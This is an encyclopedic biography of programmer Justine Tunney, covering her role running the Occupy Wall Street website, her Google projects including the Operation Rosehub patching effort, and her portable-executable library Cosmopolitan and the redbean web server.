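# Justine Tunney: from Occupy Wall Street and Google to Cosmopolitan and llamafile

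## Running the website of Occupy Wall Street

Justine Tunney (born 1984), known as jart on the code-hosting site GitHub, is an American programmer and former political activist. In July 2011 she registered what became the main website of the Occupy Wall Street protests. She worked at Google as a software engineer from 2012 to 2018. She then wrote Cosmopolitan, a software library that lets programmers build a single program file that runs on six operating systems. She built llamafile on it, beginning in 2023 with sponsorship from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. A llamafile packs an AI language model and the program that runs it into a single file. Mozilla.ai, a company under the Mozilla Foundation, took over the project in 2025.

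Most of Tunney's later work is open-source software, which anyone may read, change and redistribute under a published licence. People who dislike a project's direction can fork it, which means copying the code and developing the copy independently, without asking permission. The usual example is Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and that thousands of programmers have since extended. Torvalds decides what enters the main version, but he cannot stop anyone from forking it. Tunney was applying this idea to politics years before she published the programs she is best known for, and her time with Occupy is in part a test of how well it works there.

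### From an email to a headquarters

Occupy Wall Street was a protest against economic inequality and the political power of banks and large corporations. It began on 17 September 2011, when nearly a thousand people gathered in Zuccotti Park, a privately owned public square in lower Manhattan, and about three hundred of them stayed the night. Police cleared the camp on 15 November, by which time encampments had appeared in almost every major American city. The protesters had no official leaders or fixed list of demands. They made decisions by consensus in open meetings called general assemblies. Anyone present could block a proposal, and overriding a block took a nine-tenths vote.

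The idea for Occupy Wall Street came from *Adbusters*, an anti-consumerist magazine in Vancouver. Schwartz reconstructed the sequence of events in *Pre-Occupied*, a November 2011 New Yorker article. In June, *Adbusters*' senior editor, Micah White, suggested three web addresses to its founder, Kalle Lasn, who chose OccupyWallStreet.org and registered it on the evening of the 9th. On 13 July, *Adbusters* sent its subscribers an email that dealt only with the planned occupation. Tunney, then twenty-six, read it fifteen minutes later in her RSS feed, a list of new items from websites she followed. The next day she registered OccupyWallSt.org, which became the movement's online headquarters rather than the magazine's address.

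Tunney ran the website with a small team. They described themselves as an affinity group, activists' term for a small self-governing circle, and said they belonged neither to Adbusters nor to the New York City General Assembly, the meeting that planned the occupation. According to The Nation's *Breaking Up With Occupy* (2013), by Nathan Schneider, who had known Tunney since the occupation's early days, she had recently cashed out of a technology company she had helped start, and she travelled to New York at weekends for the assembly's planning meetings. The team's independence almost immediately led to a dispute with the assembly, which had wrecked its own first website and wanted control of hers. She refused, and many participants called her an authoritarian for it. During the occupation, Schneider found her watching the server on a laptop while following police radio through an earpiece.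 She told him she was "just another geek trying to help out with the revolution."

*Infographic* (Captain, 2011), an article for the business magazine Fast Company, put the site at 4.7 million unique visitors between 18 September and 28 October, and called it the closest thing the movement had to an official website. Such counts tend to run high, since one person with a phone and a laptop can register as two visitors. The site's busiest day came later, on 17 November, two days after the eviction, according to Harrison Schultz, a market researcher who had helped to develop the site and who studied the movement's web statistics. He gave the date in an interview for Waging Nonviolence's *How OWS’ ‘anti-market research analyst’ helps the movement go viral* (2012).

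It is harder to say how much the website helped the protest. Schultz thought that street action drove online attention more than the reverse. Online activity surged after a police officer used pepper spray, after the mass arrests on the Brooklyn Bridge and after the eviction, and no later event came near those levels. Schultz and Héctor Cordero-Guzmán, a professor at Baruch College, also surveyed visitors on the site. In the October 2011 survey that Captain reported, 43 per cent of 5,006 visitors said that they had taken part in a protest. In the survey around May Day 2012, 78.8 per cent of 1,322 respondents supported the protests and 22.2 per cent regularly joined them. Respondents chose to take part, and the questions differed between the two surveys, so the figures cannot establish a decline in participation. They do suggest that much of the site's audience used it to follow Occupy from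 home.

### Deference and the right to fork

Occupy rejected leaders, but its most visible outlet was run by a few people whom no assembly had chosen. Tunney defended this to Schwartz by comparing Occupy to Linux. She said Occupy had leadership in the sense that people deferred to one another, as programmers defer to Torvalds, but "the moment people stop respecting Torvalds, they can fork it." On this view, influence doesn't need a vote to be legitimate, because it lasts only as long as others choose to go along with it.

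She applied the argument to her own position. She told Schwartz that running the site might turn out to be the greatest thing she worked on in her life, but that it would slowly become irrelevant as other occupations, with their own websites, gained prominence over the coming weeks and months. She said of the authority that came with running it, "We can't hold on to any of that," or words very close to it, and added that the team did not want to. Schwartz had the impression that she found this outcome desirable as well as inevitable.

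The comparison with forking software holds up to a point. Anyone could start another Occupy website, and Occupy.com and OccupyTogether.org were both running by 2012. But a fork cannot copy the name. A web address leads to one site at a time, and whoever holds the registration decides which. A Twitter account works the same way, since the followers stay with the account and whoever has the password controls it. Software has a version of this problem too, since Torvalds owns the trademark on the word Linux, but a programmer who forks Linux at least gets a complete working system. An activist who forked OccupyWallSt.org would have copied some text but had to start without any readers.

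The site faded as the movement shrank. Tunney had expected a rival to displace it, but none did. By September 2013, when Schneider's article appeared, she was spending a few hours a week maintaining the site, and she told him that Occupy was now "mostly bickering on mailing lists." She had also turned against consensus decision-making and was writing polemics against it. She now worked at Google, which she called "the one company I don't hate," and she contrasted its civil, productive meetings with the screaming she remembered from Occupy's.

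### The dispute over @OccupyWallSt

In February 2014 Tunney took sole control of the Twitter account @OccupyWallSt, which she had created in 2011 and which other activists had later had access to. She announced that the account was back under the management of its founder. The Independent's *Occupy Wall Street leader calls for Google's Eric Schmidt to be made…* reported the next month that it had nearly 200,000 followers.

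Tunney wrote, "I was the founding organizer of this movement," according to BuzzFeed News' *Occupy Wall Street's Final Implosion*. This is narrower than the claim many retellings attribute to her, that she founded Occupy. In the same messages, she complained that Google's search results named another organiser, Justin Wedes, as the founder, and she asked followers to report the error and supply Micah White's name instead.

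Other organisers objected to the takeover more than to the title. Tim Fitzgerald said people were asking why Tunney was taking their movement from them. Shawn Carrié said that she had shut him out of the account months earlier, and that he regretted not taking it himself when he had the password, implying that one side or the other was bound to seize it. A petition on Change.org asked her to give up the website's blog as well. Wedes, who called her move an "insurrection", offered to read out a statement from her on a conference call that evening so that the group could draft a response. She asked him whether they were now rival political factions.

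In her reply to BuzzFeed News, Tunney denied that there was any fight. She wrote that White had founded the movement by publishing the call to action, and that she had been the founding organiser and had run "all the behind the scenes logistics." She said Occupy was leaderless because she had never wanted to lead it and did not want anyone else to have authority over her. She also accused the outlet of quoting only her political enemies, some of whom she said had harassed her.

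The record from 2011 supports part of this. Nobody disputes that she built the website within a day of the call or that she came to the early meetings, but "all" the logistics is an overstatement. Schwartz described work in which Tunney does not figure: a Tactical Committee scouted and chose Zuccotti Park, a finance group looked after some $450,000 in donations, and experienced facilitators such as Marisa Holmes and the anthropologist David Graeber kept the assemblies going.

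Wedes argued against her in Resilience's *On founders and keepers of Occupy Wall Street* (2014). He called Google's answer absurd because a founder is someone who initiates a thing, and he had merely been caught up in it. He did not want anyone else to be called a founder either. He described participants as "keepers" of the movement and warned that the temptation for individuals to hoard its social media accounts would be its downfall unless participants resisted it together.

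Seven months later, in September 2014, a group of fellow activists sued Wedes in a similar dispute over a different account, @OccupyWallStNYC, which had 177,000 followers. According to ABA Journal's *Activists sue over ownership of Twitter account used in Occupy Wall Street*, the suit alleged that he had locked them out of the account and sought $500,000 in damages. The February dispute is hard to attribute to Tunney's character alone, because the movement had never settled who owned its accounts, and its assembly had since dissolved, leaving no body with the standing to decide.

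### The petition of March 2014

On 19 March 2014 Tunney posted a petition on We the People, the White House's petition website. 9to5Google's *Occupy Wall Street co-founder* (2014) reprinted the text. She respectfully told President Obama that "the Washington regime" had grown incompetent and asked him to call a national referendum on retiring all government employees on full pensions, transferring administrative authority to the technology industry, and making Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, "CEO of America."

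Press accounts slightly exaggerated the petition. The Independent reported that she called on Obama to resign, and *Occupy Wall Street organizer wants Google to run the country* (Sampson, 2014) reported that she wanted to hand the government's authority to Google. The petition does not explicitly make either demand, though appointing Schmidt comes close to the second. It received far more coverage than support. The White House promised a reply to petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within a month. This one had two signatures when 9to5Google wrote about it the next day, and 26 a day later.

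Tunney probably meant the argument behind her petition but did not expect anyone to carry out the plan. Vice (2014) treated the petition as a stunt, and a proposal to pension off the entire federal workforce does read like one, but Tunney defended it seriously and at length. She told the Telegraph, in remarks that The Independent repeated, that Schmidt had built a benevolent corporation and might be able to do the same for government. She added that she knew politicians would not listen, and that she wanted to raise awareness of "radical solutions". On Twitter she argued that the government was already a corporation: "All we're doing here is finding a better corporation to run ..." In her fullest explanation, which Vice printed, she said that she had spent years fighting capitalism and had helped to start an international movement, but that the effort had failed. If corporate rule could not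 be overthrown, she reasoned, the next best thing was to choose a better corporation.

Critics offered two other explanations. Yasha Levine of the technology news site PandoDaily, whom Sampson quoted, had observed in February that Tunney came to see some corporations as good around the time she got a well-paid job at one. Her published praise of Google does date from after she joined. But her quarrel with the General Assembly began in the summer of 2011, before she had any such job, so the salary cannot explain the whole change.

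The other explanation is the influence of Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who had argued since 2007, under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, that the United States has too much democracy and needs a single ruler. Corey Pein argued for this explanation in *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, a hostile essay on Yarvin and his admirers that The Baffler published in May 2014. Pein pointed out that the petition's first item repeats a phrase from a 2012 talk in which Yarvin also called for a "national CEO". He also noted that Tunney had told her Twitter followers in April to "Read Mencius Moldbug." That tweet came after the petition, so it does not show where the petition came from. The wording of the petition is better evidence. Its three short points contain two phrases that sound borrowed from Yarvin, which makes it probable that she had his scheme in mind. Neither the petition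 nor the tweet shows how much more of his thinking she accepted.

In 2014, as in 2011, Tunney thought the American government ought to go, wanted it to go peacefully, and looked to software for a model of what should replace it. But her model had changed from the open-source project to the company. In 2011 she had described authority as something that followers lend and can take back at any time, and had said that she was content to lose her own. The petition would have given administrative power to one industry and named Schmidt to head it. A referendum would have approved the transfer, but the petition's three points set no term of office, included no procedure for dismissing Schmidt, and gave dissenters no equivalent of a fork.

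## Software engineering at Google, 2012 to 2018

Tunney had been at Google for about two years when she posted her petition in March 2014, and she stayed for another four. Much of her work there was on software for other programmers. Google published a good deal of it as open source, so anyone can see what the systems do. Her share of the code is harder to determine, because these were team projects and Google's announcements did not always name the team.

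### Domain names and build tools

AI Engineer's *Justine Tunney*, a speaker biography from a conference where she appeared in 2024, credits her with work on Nomulus, the software Google uses to run its top-level domains. A top-level domain is the last part of a web address, such as .com or .app. Each has a registry, the master record of who holds every name under it. The public buys names from registrars, which pass the orders on to the registry. This separation lets an owner move a name from one registrar to another without losing it, as McIlwain (2016) explained in *Introducing Nomulus*. Nomulus began in 2011, when ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, announced the largest expansion of top-level domains so far and Google applied to run some of the new ones. Google's top-level domains now include .google, .app, .how and .soy, according to Google's *Nomulus*, the project's public code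 page.

Control of Occupy's website had depended on one entry in the .org registry. At Google, Tunney worked on a safeguard against the failure of a whole registry, which *Justine Tunney's Web Page* lists among her projects as "registry data escrow." Every day, the registry sends a complete export of its ownership records to an independent company, so that another operator can take over after a serious failure. ICANN requires this of all new top-level domains.

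Her next projects concerned Bazel, Google's build tool, which turns source code into finished programs. Google used Bazel to build most of its software, according to the introduction that accompanied *Support multiple mirror URLs for external repos*, a change to the tool's download system. Bazel saves time by storing earlier results and running many steps at once. It also aims for reproducibility, meaning that the same source code should yield a bit-for-bit identical file on any machine.

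Bazel uses a set of rules to handle each programming language. Tunney's list includes Closure Rules, a set for JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, which she describes as an "ivory tower javascript build system". The project dates from March 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software that reproduces the project's documentation. Its developers wanted to give outsiders the methods that Google used for sites such as Gmail. A programmer declares the parts of a website and how they depend on one another, and Bazel determines how to build it. The accompanying compiler checks the code more strictly than usual and shrinks it so that it loads faster. The developers admitted that code written for it was as wordy as Java.

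Tunney is listed under a Google email address as a contributor to two more parts of Bazel, a set of supporting tools and a set of rules for the language Rust. Pigweed and Fuchsia, both Google software projects, keep these contributor lists with their copies of the code. The lists include people who have signed Google's contributor agreement and may submit changes, so they confirm her connection with the project but not how much she contributed.

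### TensorFlow and TensorBoard

Tunney (2024) wrote in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship* that she got her first AI job in 2015, the year Google released TensorFlow, its open-source library for building and training neural networks. Google's own pages show her working in the field from 2017. She signed a post that March as a software engineer on TensorFlow, and another in September as a member of Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups.

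The September post was about TensorBoard, a tool that charts a TensorFlow model's progress during training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many rounds and can take days. The most basic chart plots the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the right ones, which should fall as training proceeds. Others show the model's structure or how the spread of its weights changes, according to TensorFlow's *TensorBoard*.

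TensorBoard at first came with a fixed set of charts, and people outside the TensorFlow team found it very hard to add their own. Zeng and Tunney (2017), in *Build your own Machine Learning Visualizations with the new TensorBoard API*, announced a plugin system that let researchers add charts without having to maintain a private fork of TensorBoard. A plugin has one component that collects data during training, another that serves the data, and a page that displays it. The team converted TensorBoard's existing charts to plugins so that developers could use them as examples. Chris Anderson, a master's student, had already used the plugin system to make Beholder, which shows a model's internal values as live video during training.

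According to AI Engineer's biography, Tunney was a technical lead on TensorBoard. Google's announcement described both signatories only as software engineers, which neither confirms nor rules out the lead role. Zeng and Tunney also credited two colleagues, Dandelion Mané and William Chargin, with crucial roles in building the plugin system.

### The Mad Gadget flaw

Tunney's best-documented work at Google was a side project called Operation Rosehub. In 2016, about fifty Google employees spent part of their working time repairing a security flaw in other people's software. Tunney described the effort in *Operation Rosehub* (2017), on the Google Open Source Blog.

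The flaw affected programs written in Java, a language that many businesses use for their internal systems. A Java program keeps its data in objects, which combine data with code for handling it. To send an object across a network, the program converts it into a string of bytes, and the receiving program rebuilds it in a step called deserialization. The bytes specify which kinds of object to rebuild, and rebuilding them can trigger some of the attached code. An attacker who can supply the bytes can therefore choose which objects the program rebuilds and which code it runs.

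The attacker can choose only from code that the program is able to load. Apache Commons Collections, a free library for handling groups of data, contained seven classes (definitions of kinds of object) that an attacker could use to run any command on the machine. Security researchers call such classes gadgets, and Google's staff called this flaw Mad Gadget. A program was at risk if the library was among the files it could load, even if it never used the seven classes. The Hacker News (2017) pointed out that the attacker did not need to log in either. Tunney compared the situation to hiring a bank teller who had been trained to hand over all the money to anyone who asked politely.

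An attack therefore required the library to be present and the program to rebuild objects from data that an outsider could supply. Updating the library addressed only the first condition, so similar classes in another library could expose the program again. But the update usually meant changing a single line, which is a much smaller job than redesigning how a business application receives messages.

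A consultant at FoxGlove Security demonstrated attacks in November 2015, according to eWeek. The targets included WebLogic and WebSphere, which large organisations use to run Java applications. Oracle, IBM, Cisco and other companies then disclosed that the flaw affected them. Open-source projects reacted more slowly because they depend largely on volunteers and have no staff assigned to read security notices.

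In March 2016 a Google employee who had noticed that several prominent open-source libraries still used vulnerable versions began sending them pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. She then recruited colleagues to help. Tunney never names this employee in her account, but it was very probably Tunney herself, since AI Engineer's biography says she organised the operation. She thanked 39 contributors in alphabetical order, including herself near the end. This is a modest way to tell the story for someone who had argued in public about her title in Occupy two years earlier.

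### Searching GitHub for the old version

The volunteers soon found that the problem was bigger than it had looked, because Java projects are built on top of one another. Fixing the Spring Framework, a popular foundation for business applications, also helped every project that depended on it, directly or indirectly. But a project that upgraded Spring could still pick up the old library through another dependency, and Maven, a common Java build tool, did not reliably discard the older copy. The volunteers decided to remove the old version from as many projects as possible, so they needed a list of the projects that used it.

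They made one with BigQuery, Google's service for searching very large datasets, which held a public copy of open-source code from GitHub. A Maven project lists the libraries it needs in a file called pom.xml. Tunney published a query that found every pom.xml containing both the library's name and the version number 3.2.1, then ranked the files by how many copies of a project they appeared in. This was a rough guide to popularity, since each fork carries the same history as the original project. The search took a couple of minutes, and the team found 2,600 projects that still referred directly to insecure versions.

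Sending the fixes took longer because GitHub had nothing like Rosie, the tool Google engineers use to make one change across code that belongs to hundreds of teams, so the volunteers edited the projects by hand. They worked in their 20% time, the fifth of the working week that Google let employees spend on projects of their choice, and organised themselves on company-wide mailing lists. Management had not asked for the work but supported it, and some managers joined in. The patches went out within weeks. TechTarget called Rosehub a twelve-month project, but twelve months was the gap between the operation and Tunney's post about it.

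Tunney had complained of the bickering on Occupy's mailing lists, but Rosehub's volunteers got through their work quickly. Their task was easier, though, because a typical fix was one line long and volunteers did not have to agree with each other before sending one.

### What the operation achieved

In her Google Open Source Blog post, Tunney gave 2,600 as the number of projects the search found. The Hacker News instead reported that the volunteers patched more than 2,600 projects, and Tunney's own list of publications has the line "patching mad gadget in 2,600 github repos". She opened the blog post by saying that the team had patched the flaw in thousands of projects, but in the results she wrote only that "patches were sent to many projects". She didn't say how many pull requests were sent or accepted. Some projects on GitHub have no active maintainer to accept a patch, so the number repaired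 was probably well below the number found.

The search also missed vulnerable projects. Tunney named five affected versions of the library, from 3.0 to 4.0, and the query she published covered only one of them, though the team may have run others. It would not have found projects that used a build tool other than Maven, or that got the library only through another dependency. It could also match safe projects, because the name and the number only had to appear somewhere in the same file. A project with a safe copy of the library and version 3.2.1 of something else would have matched. Even a correct match did not prove that an attacker could get in, because the query did not check whether the program rebuilt objects from outsiders' data.

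The largest gap was software that is not open source, and Tunney's main example of the danger involved such software. In late 2016 an attacker encrypted computer systems at the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, demanded a ransom in Bitcoin and threatened to release stolen data. Tunney wrote that the attacker had used the same flaw, "according to reports of the incident", but did not identify the reports. If they were right, the flaw was still dangerous a year after its disclosure. The attack is not evidence that Rosehub worked, and Tunney did not present it as a success. She wrote that if the agency's software had been open source, her team might have been able to alert it to the flaw. The agency would still have had to install the corrected version.

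Tunney thought the usual practice of publishing a warning and leaving each project to act on it had failed, because five months of warnings had not reached even some prominent projects. Sending a ready-made fix spares maintainers most of the work but still lets them decide whether to accept it. An unrequested public fix can also point attackers to a vulnerable project, but that risk was small here because the flaw was already well known and anyone could have run the same search. There is a good case for the method even without a count of accepted fixes, because it took fifty people only a few weeks of part-time work, and each accepted fix removed a known danger from a project and often from others that depended on it.

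### Leaving Google

Tunney left Google in 2018 and went back to being, as she later put it, "an open source hobbyist developer". She lived on savings from her six years at the company while she wrote new code, which she released under the ISC licence. This short licence lets anyone use and sell the code as long as they keep the author's copyright notice. She knew that such a licence would make it hard to earn a living from the code.

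## Cosmopolitan, Actually Portable Executable and redbean: one program file for six operating systems

Much of the code that Tunney wrote after leaving Google dealt with the old problem of making one program run on several operating systems. A developer who wants a program to run on Windows, macOS and Linux normally has to build, test and distribute a separate version for each, even when the computers have the same kind of processor and could carry out the same instructions.

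One obstacle is that operating systems use different formats for executables, the files they load and run as programs. An executable opens with a header that specifies what to copy into memory and where to start running the program. Windows uses the Portable Executable format, whose files begin with the letters MZ. Linux and the BSD family of Unix systems use ELF, and macOS uses Mach-O. Linux does not recognise a Windows header, so it cannot load the file.

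The other obstacle appears once the program is running. To open a file, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each kind of request has a number, and the numbers differ between systems. On an ordinary PC, the classic request to open a file is number 2 on Linux and number 5 on FreeBSD. Programmers rarely see these numbers because a C library (libc), a layer of standard functions, makes the system calls for them. But most C libraries work with one operating system at a time, so a compiled program contains the numbers for that system only.

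Java gets round both obstacles with a virtual machine, a program that carries out Java instructions on any computer where it is installed. Tunney wanted ordinary C programs to run everywhere with nothing installed beforehand. To do this, she created Cosmopolitan, a C library that can make the system calls of several operating systems, and Actually Portable Executable (APE), a file format that all of them accept. Tunney (2020) introduced both in *αcτµαlly pδrταblε εxεcµταblε*, an essay whose Greek-lettered title is the name of the format. The six systems are Linux, Windows, macOS, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD. She sometimes counts seven, because an APE file can also start on a PC with no operating system.

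### A Windows program that is also a shell script

An APE file begins with the characters `MZqFpD='`. Windows recognises the `MZ`, follows a pointer to the rest of the Windows header, and runs the program. It ignores most of the bytes in between, which are left over from MS-DOS.

The file has no header that the other five systems recognize. People usually start programs on those systems from a shell, which interprets typed commands. If the kernel rejects a file, the shell tries to run it as a script, a text file of commands. Modern scripts usually open with a "shebang" line naming the program that should interpret them, but Unix shell scripts in the 1970s had no such line, and shells still accept scripts without one. While studying old code, Tunney noticed that she could exploit this. A shell reads `MZqFpD='` as the start of an ordinary instruction to store text under the name MZqFpD. Everything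 up to the closing quotation mark is part of that text, so the shell skips the Windows header and runs the commands that follow.

In the 2020 version, those commands wrote an ELF header over the beginning of the file and started it again. The first run therefore turned the file into an ordinary program for one system. Linux distributions and build systems had trouble packaging files that changed themselves this way. Tunney (2022) replaced the method in *APE Loader*. The script now hands the file to a small program named `ape`. If `ape` isn't installed, the script extracts a 4 KB version stored inside the file to a temporary folder or the user's home folder. The loader scans the first 4,096 bytes for the command that would have written the ELF header and applies the change to a private copy in memory, leaving the original file unchanged. It loads the rest of the program from disk as needed.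 Anyone who wants the old behaviour can run the program with `--assimilate`, which converts it permanently to the local format.

Going through the shell adds a little time. In Tunney's tests on Linux in June 2022, a shell took about 515 microseconds to start and finish an APE program that used the loader, compared with 204 for the self-modifying kind and 213 for a tiny ordinary Linux program. The difference matters only to software that starts thousands of programs in a row.

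A more serious weakness is that the trick needs a shell. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, pointed out in 2020 that the kernel cannot run a script that has no shebang line, so a program that tries to launch the file without a shell will fail. This happened with Python's tool for starting other programs, with old versions of the fish shell and with zsh. GitPedia's *Cosmopolitan*, a copy of the project's documentation from June 2026, recommends running the file through the standard shell, `sh`. Tunney also sent zsh a fix, which has been included since version 5.9.

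On some Linux computers, an APE file never reaches the shell because of binfmt_misc, a Linux setting that assigns files with particular opening bytes to a particular program. Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux, can be registered to open every file that starts with MZ, so Linux passes it APE files as if they were Windows programs. Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a Linux environment inside Windows, has a similar rule, and the documentation still describes APE files as normally unsafe there until the user turns the rule off. Tunney's fix for Linux is to register the longer opening `MZqFpD` with binfmt_misc and assign it to `ape`. In her 2022 tests, this also cut the launch time from 515 microseconds to 208. However, the fix requires administrator rights, which takes away part of the advantage of running without installation.

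Security software can also flag or block APE programs that have nothing wrong with them, and a user who sees a malware warning can't easily tell that it is false. APE files are polyglots, meaning that they are valid in more than one format at once, and malware authors have long used polyglots to slip past scanners. Tunney (2026) wrote in *Social Animus* that antivirus products flagged her programs as malware for years, although she had tried to follow each system's documented practices. The project's download site, *Cosmopolitan Software* (cosmo.zip), advises Windows users to choose files with a version number in the name, because the project cannot guarantee that Microsoft's scanner won't flag the others. In *Catching up with the Cosmopolitan ecosystem* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison describes having to get past a Mac's security prompts before his first APE program would run.

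An APE file can also be a ZIP archive. Most file formats put their identifying mark at the beginning, but ZIP software starts reading from an index at the end, so a program can occupy the front of a file and an archive the back. On Windows 10, users can open the archive by renaming the APE file so that it ends in .zip. Developers can store a program's data there, such as its time-zone tables, and users can change the contents without recompiling the program. Tunney originally licensed APE under the GPL, which obliged distributors to supply source code, so the standard build packed the source into the archive. This increased the size of one version of the Game of Life, a simple simulation, from 12 KB to 216 KB. She moved APE to the permissive ISC licence in December 2020.

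Other programmers have since tried similar combinations. Hackaday's *Windows?* covered a file inspired by Tunney's that works on Windows, on Linux and as a web page, and said that readers probably shouldn't make one.

### Choosing the system call at run time

A file that loads on Windows still won't work if it then makes Linux system calls, so each program built with Cosmopolitan contains the code for all the supported systems. When it starts, it detects which one it is running on. The Windows header points to a separate starting point, which identifies the system as Windows. On the other systems, the startup code checks values left by the kernel or the loader.

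Suppose the program then calls `open` on `hello.txt`. On Linux, Cosmopolitan puts the Linux number for the request and the memory address of the file name into the processor, then executes an instruction that passes control to the kernel. The kernel opens the file and returns a small number, the file descriptor, which the program uses to read from the file. On Windows, Cosmopolitan converts the name to the text encoding Windows uses, translates the Unix-style options, and calls a function in KERNEL32, a library that comes with every copy of Windows. Windows returns its own kind of reference. Cosmopolitan stores this in a table and gives the program an ordinary file descriptor, so the same call to `open` returns the same kind of result on both systems.

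Options and error codes need translating too. The option to create a file if it does not exist is 64 on Linux and 512 on macOS. An ordinary compiler copies the right number into the program. In Tunney's 2020 design, these values stay blank until the program starts, when Cosmopolitan fills them in for the system it is running on. Tunney wrote in 2020 that this was "barely an issue" except with C's `switch` statement, which selects among cases by number and needs the numbers in advance. But much existing software uses `switch` with these values, and it built smoothly only after Gautham Venkatasubramanian, a PhD student, spent a few weekends in 2023 modifying the language so that `switch` could work with values filled in at startup.

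Tunney's 2020 examples included a 16 KB "hello world" program, which she said was about a hundredth the size of the equivalent in Google's language Go. Developers can leave out support for systems they don't need. Since an early release, they have been able to build a program for Linux alone, according to NewReleases' *Cosmopolitan v0.2*.

Tunney expected such programs to last for decades without maintenance. She argued that the numbers behind system calls had barely changed in forty years, and that "Platforms can't break them without breaking themselves." She has been right so far about Linux, where the documentation lists support back to a version from 2007. For OpenBSD, however, the documentation now lists support only for version 7.3, from 2023, "or earlier", so users who update can lose the ability to run these files. On Macs with ARM processors, Tunney herself moved away from the original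 idea. The loader there goes through Apple's official libraries, which she said made Apple less likely to break people's programs. How long these files keep working therefore depends on each company or project, and Linux has an unusually strict policy of not breaking old programs.

The approach is also less suited to programs with windows, buttons and menus. Files and network connections work in broadly similar ways on all six systems, but these graphical elements do not. Programs normally draw them through shared libraries, which are separate files of code that several programs load while running, and each operating system also has its own format for these libraries. Tunney wrote in 2020 that Cosmopolitan was for people who did not care about desktop graphics, and in 2023 it still did not support them, although programs could respond to the mouse inside a text terminal. Support for shared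 libraries has improved more. NewReleases' *Cosmopolitan v3.0.2* described the first support for loading them as "very primitive". NewReleases' *Cosmopolitan v3.1* reported that, by the following version, a new function could load fairly complex ones on every system except OpenBSD.

### redbean, a website in one file

Willison (2021), in *cosmopolitan libc*, called the library "a spectacular piece of engineering", but a C library is hard to show to people who don't write C. Cosmopolitan reached a wider audience through redbean, a web server that Tunney released in February 2021. A web server normally reads a site's pages from a folder, but redbean reads them from a ZIP archive at the end of its own program file. To publish a site, its owner adds pages to the file with any ZIP tool and runs it. The owner can move the site to another computer, even one with a different operating system, by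 copying that file.

The archive also makes redbean fast. Web servers often compress pages with gzip to send them faster, and browsers unpack them on arrival. ZIP and gzip use the same underlying compression, so redbean can send the stored bytes without unpacking or recompressing them, adding only a few bytes at each end. In a log that Tunney published, redbean sends one reply in a single system call, in four pieces: 306 bytes describing the response, a 10-byte gzip opening, 511 bytes of compressed page, and an 8-byte ending.

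In March 2021 the redbean file was 500 KB, and its download page listed a speed of more than a million compressed replies a second on a cheap personal computer. In a newer test, described in *redbean 2.0* (Tunney, 2022), the server answered 1.16 million requests a second over 10,000 connections on a PC with an Intel Core i9-9900 processor. Half the replies took less than 5.7 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took 198 or more. The conditions were very favourable because the test program ran on the same computer as the server and repeatedly requested one small, already compressed page. A real site has to send its pages over a network, and often has to build them for each visitor. Tunney added that nginx, one of the most widely used web servers, had managed only half as many requests on her machine, but she did not publish its settings, so it is hard to know how fair the comparison is.

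By version 2.0, released in June 2022, redbean had grown to 1.9 MB and become a small kit for building web applications. It included the programming language Lua, the database SQLite and software for encrypted connections. The new version added a command line for changing a site while it was running, secure password storage, and a way to estimate a visitor's location from their internet address. The largest addition was a set of functions that gave Lua programs direct access to Cosmopolitan's system calls, so a script could open files or start other programs the same way on Windows and Linux. Tunney said she ran all her own websites on redbean.

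The same redbean file runs on all six systems, but one of its security features works only on OpenBSD and Linux. On those two, redbean can give up most of its privileges while it handles a request, so that a malicious extension cannot, for example, look through the computer's system folders. It does this with an OpenBSD system call that Tunney imitated on Linux.

The technology press liked it. The headline of The Register's article, as Tunney lists it on her website, begins "Unbelievably clever". Hackaday was also impressed, though it called a program that runs on any computer one of computing's "totally unachievable goals." By Tunney's count, redbean was for a time the third most upvoted hobby project in the history of Hacker News, and in 2026 she put it sixth.

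### The third edition and ARM processors

The programs described so far were built for x86-64 processors, which Intel and AMD make. ARM processors, which are used in phones, the Raspberry Pi and Apple's newer Macs, cannot run x86-64 instructions directly. In 2020, shortly before those Macs went on sale, Tunney thought the industry had more or less settled on x86-64 and was not sure why Apple wanted to leave it. She planned to support ARM by including an emulator in the file to translate x86-64 instructions as the program ran, and the project offered this for a while. According to an older copy of its documentation, *Cosmopolitan Honeybadger*, the emulator was fast enough for most purposes but not for heavy calculation such as running language models.

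Tunney (2023) announced a better solution in *Cosmopolitan Third Edition*, published on 31 October 2023. The new tools compile a program twice, once for each kind of processor, and a program named apelink joins the results into a single APE file, known as a fat binary. The release also included cosmocc, a compiler command meant to replace the usual one so that developers could build existing software for all the systems at once with few changes. Tunney used it to build dozens of established programs, including the text editor Emacs, and published them together as a 213 MB download. Willison tried the included version of Python on a Mac and wrote on Hacker News that it was "absolutely wild that this works."

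Fat binaries take up more space on disk but not necessarily in memory. Tunney compared two copies of dash, a small shell. The Linux-only copy was 107 KB and the portable one 983 KB, although the Linux-only copy also needed a separate C library of about 600 KB. When running a trivial command, the portable copy used 544 KB of memory and the Linux-only copy used 688 KB. The portable copy finished in 217 microseconds and the other in 231, but a difference of 14 microseconds in a single run is no evidence that it is faster. The memory figure is more informative, and the way operating systems load programs explains it. They load a program in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and only when the program uses them. Since apelink puts the Windows and ARM code in separate sections, an x86-64 Linux computer never loads them.

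Her other comparison was on Windows, where the portable Emacs loaded her personal settings in 1.2 seconds and the official Windows version took 2.3. Tunney considered this sufficient proof that a better C library could make software both portable and better. One program with one person's settings is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that a translation layer need not be slow, contrary to what many programmers would have assumed.

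Tunney paid for the work mainly through small donations on GitHub and Patreon until Mozilla sponsored the third edition of Cosmopolitan through MIECO, its programme for independent developers. Mozilla's support soon extended to llamafile, which uses the APE format.

### Releases and maintenance

Version 4.0 followed in January 2025, mostly with fixes to how programs start other programs and run several tasks at once, especially on Windows. According to the notes in GitHub's *Releases*, the third edition "was when things started to work", and with 4.0 they "started to work well." Version 4.0.2 came out on 6 January 2025 and was still the latest release when GitPedia copied the project's page in June 2026. Its list of known issues includes the old zsh problem and the need to register the loader on some versions of Linux.

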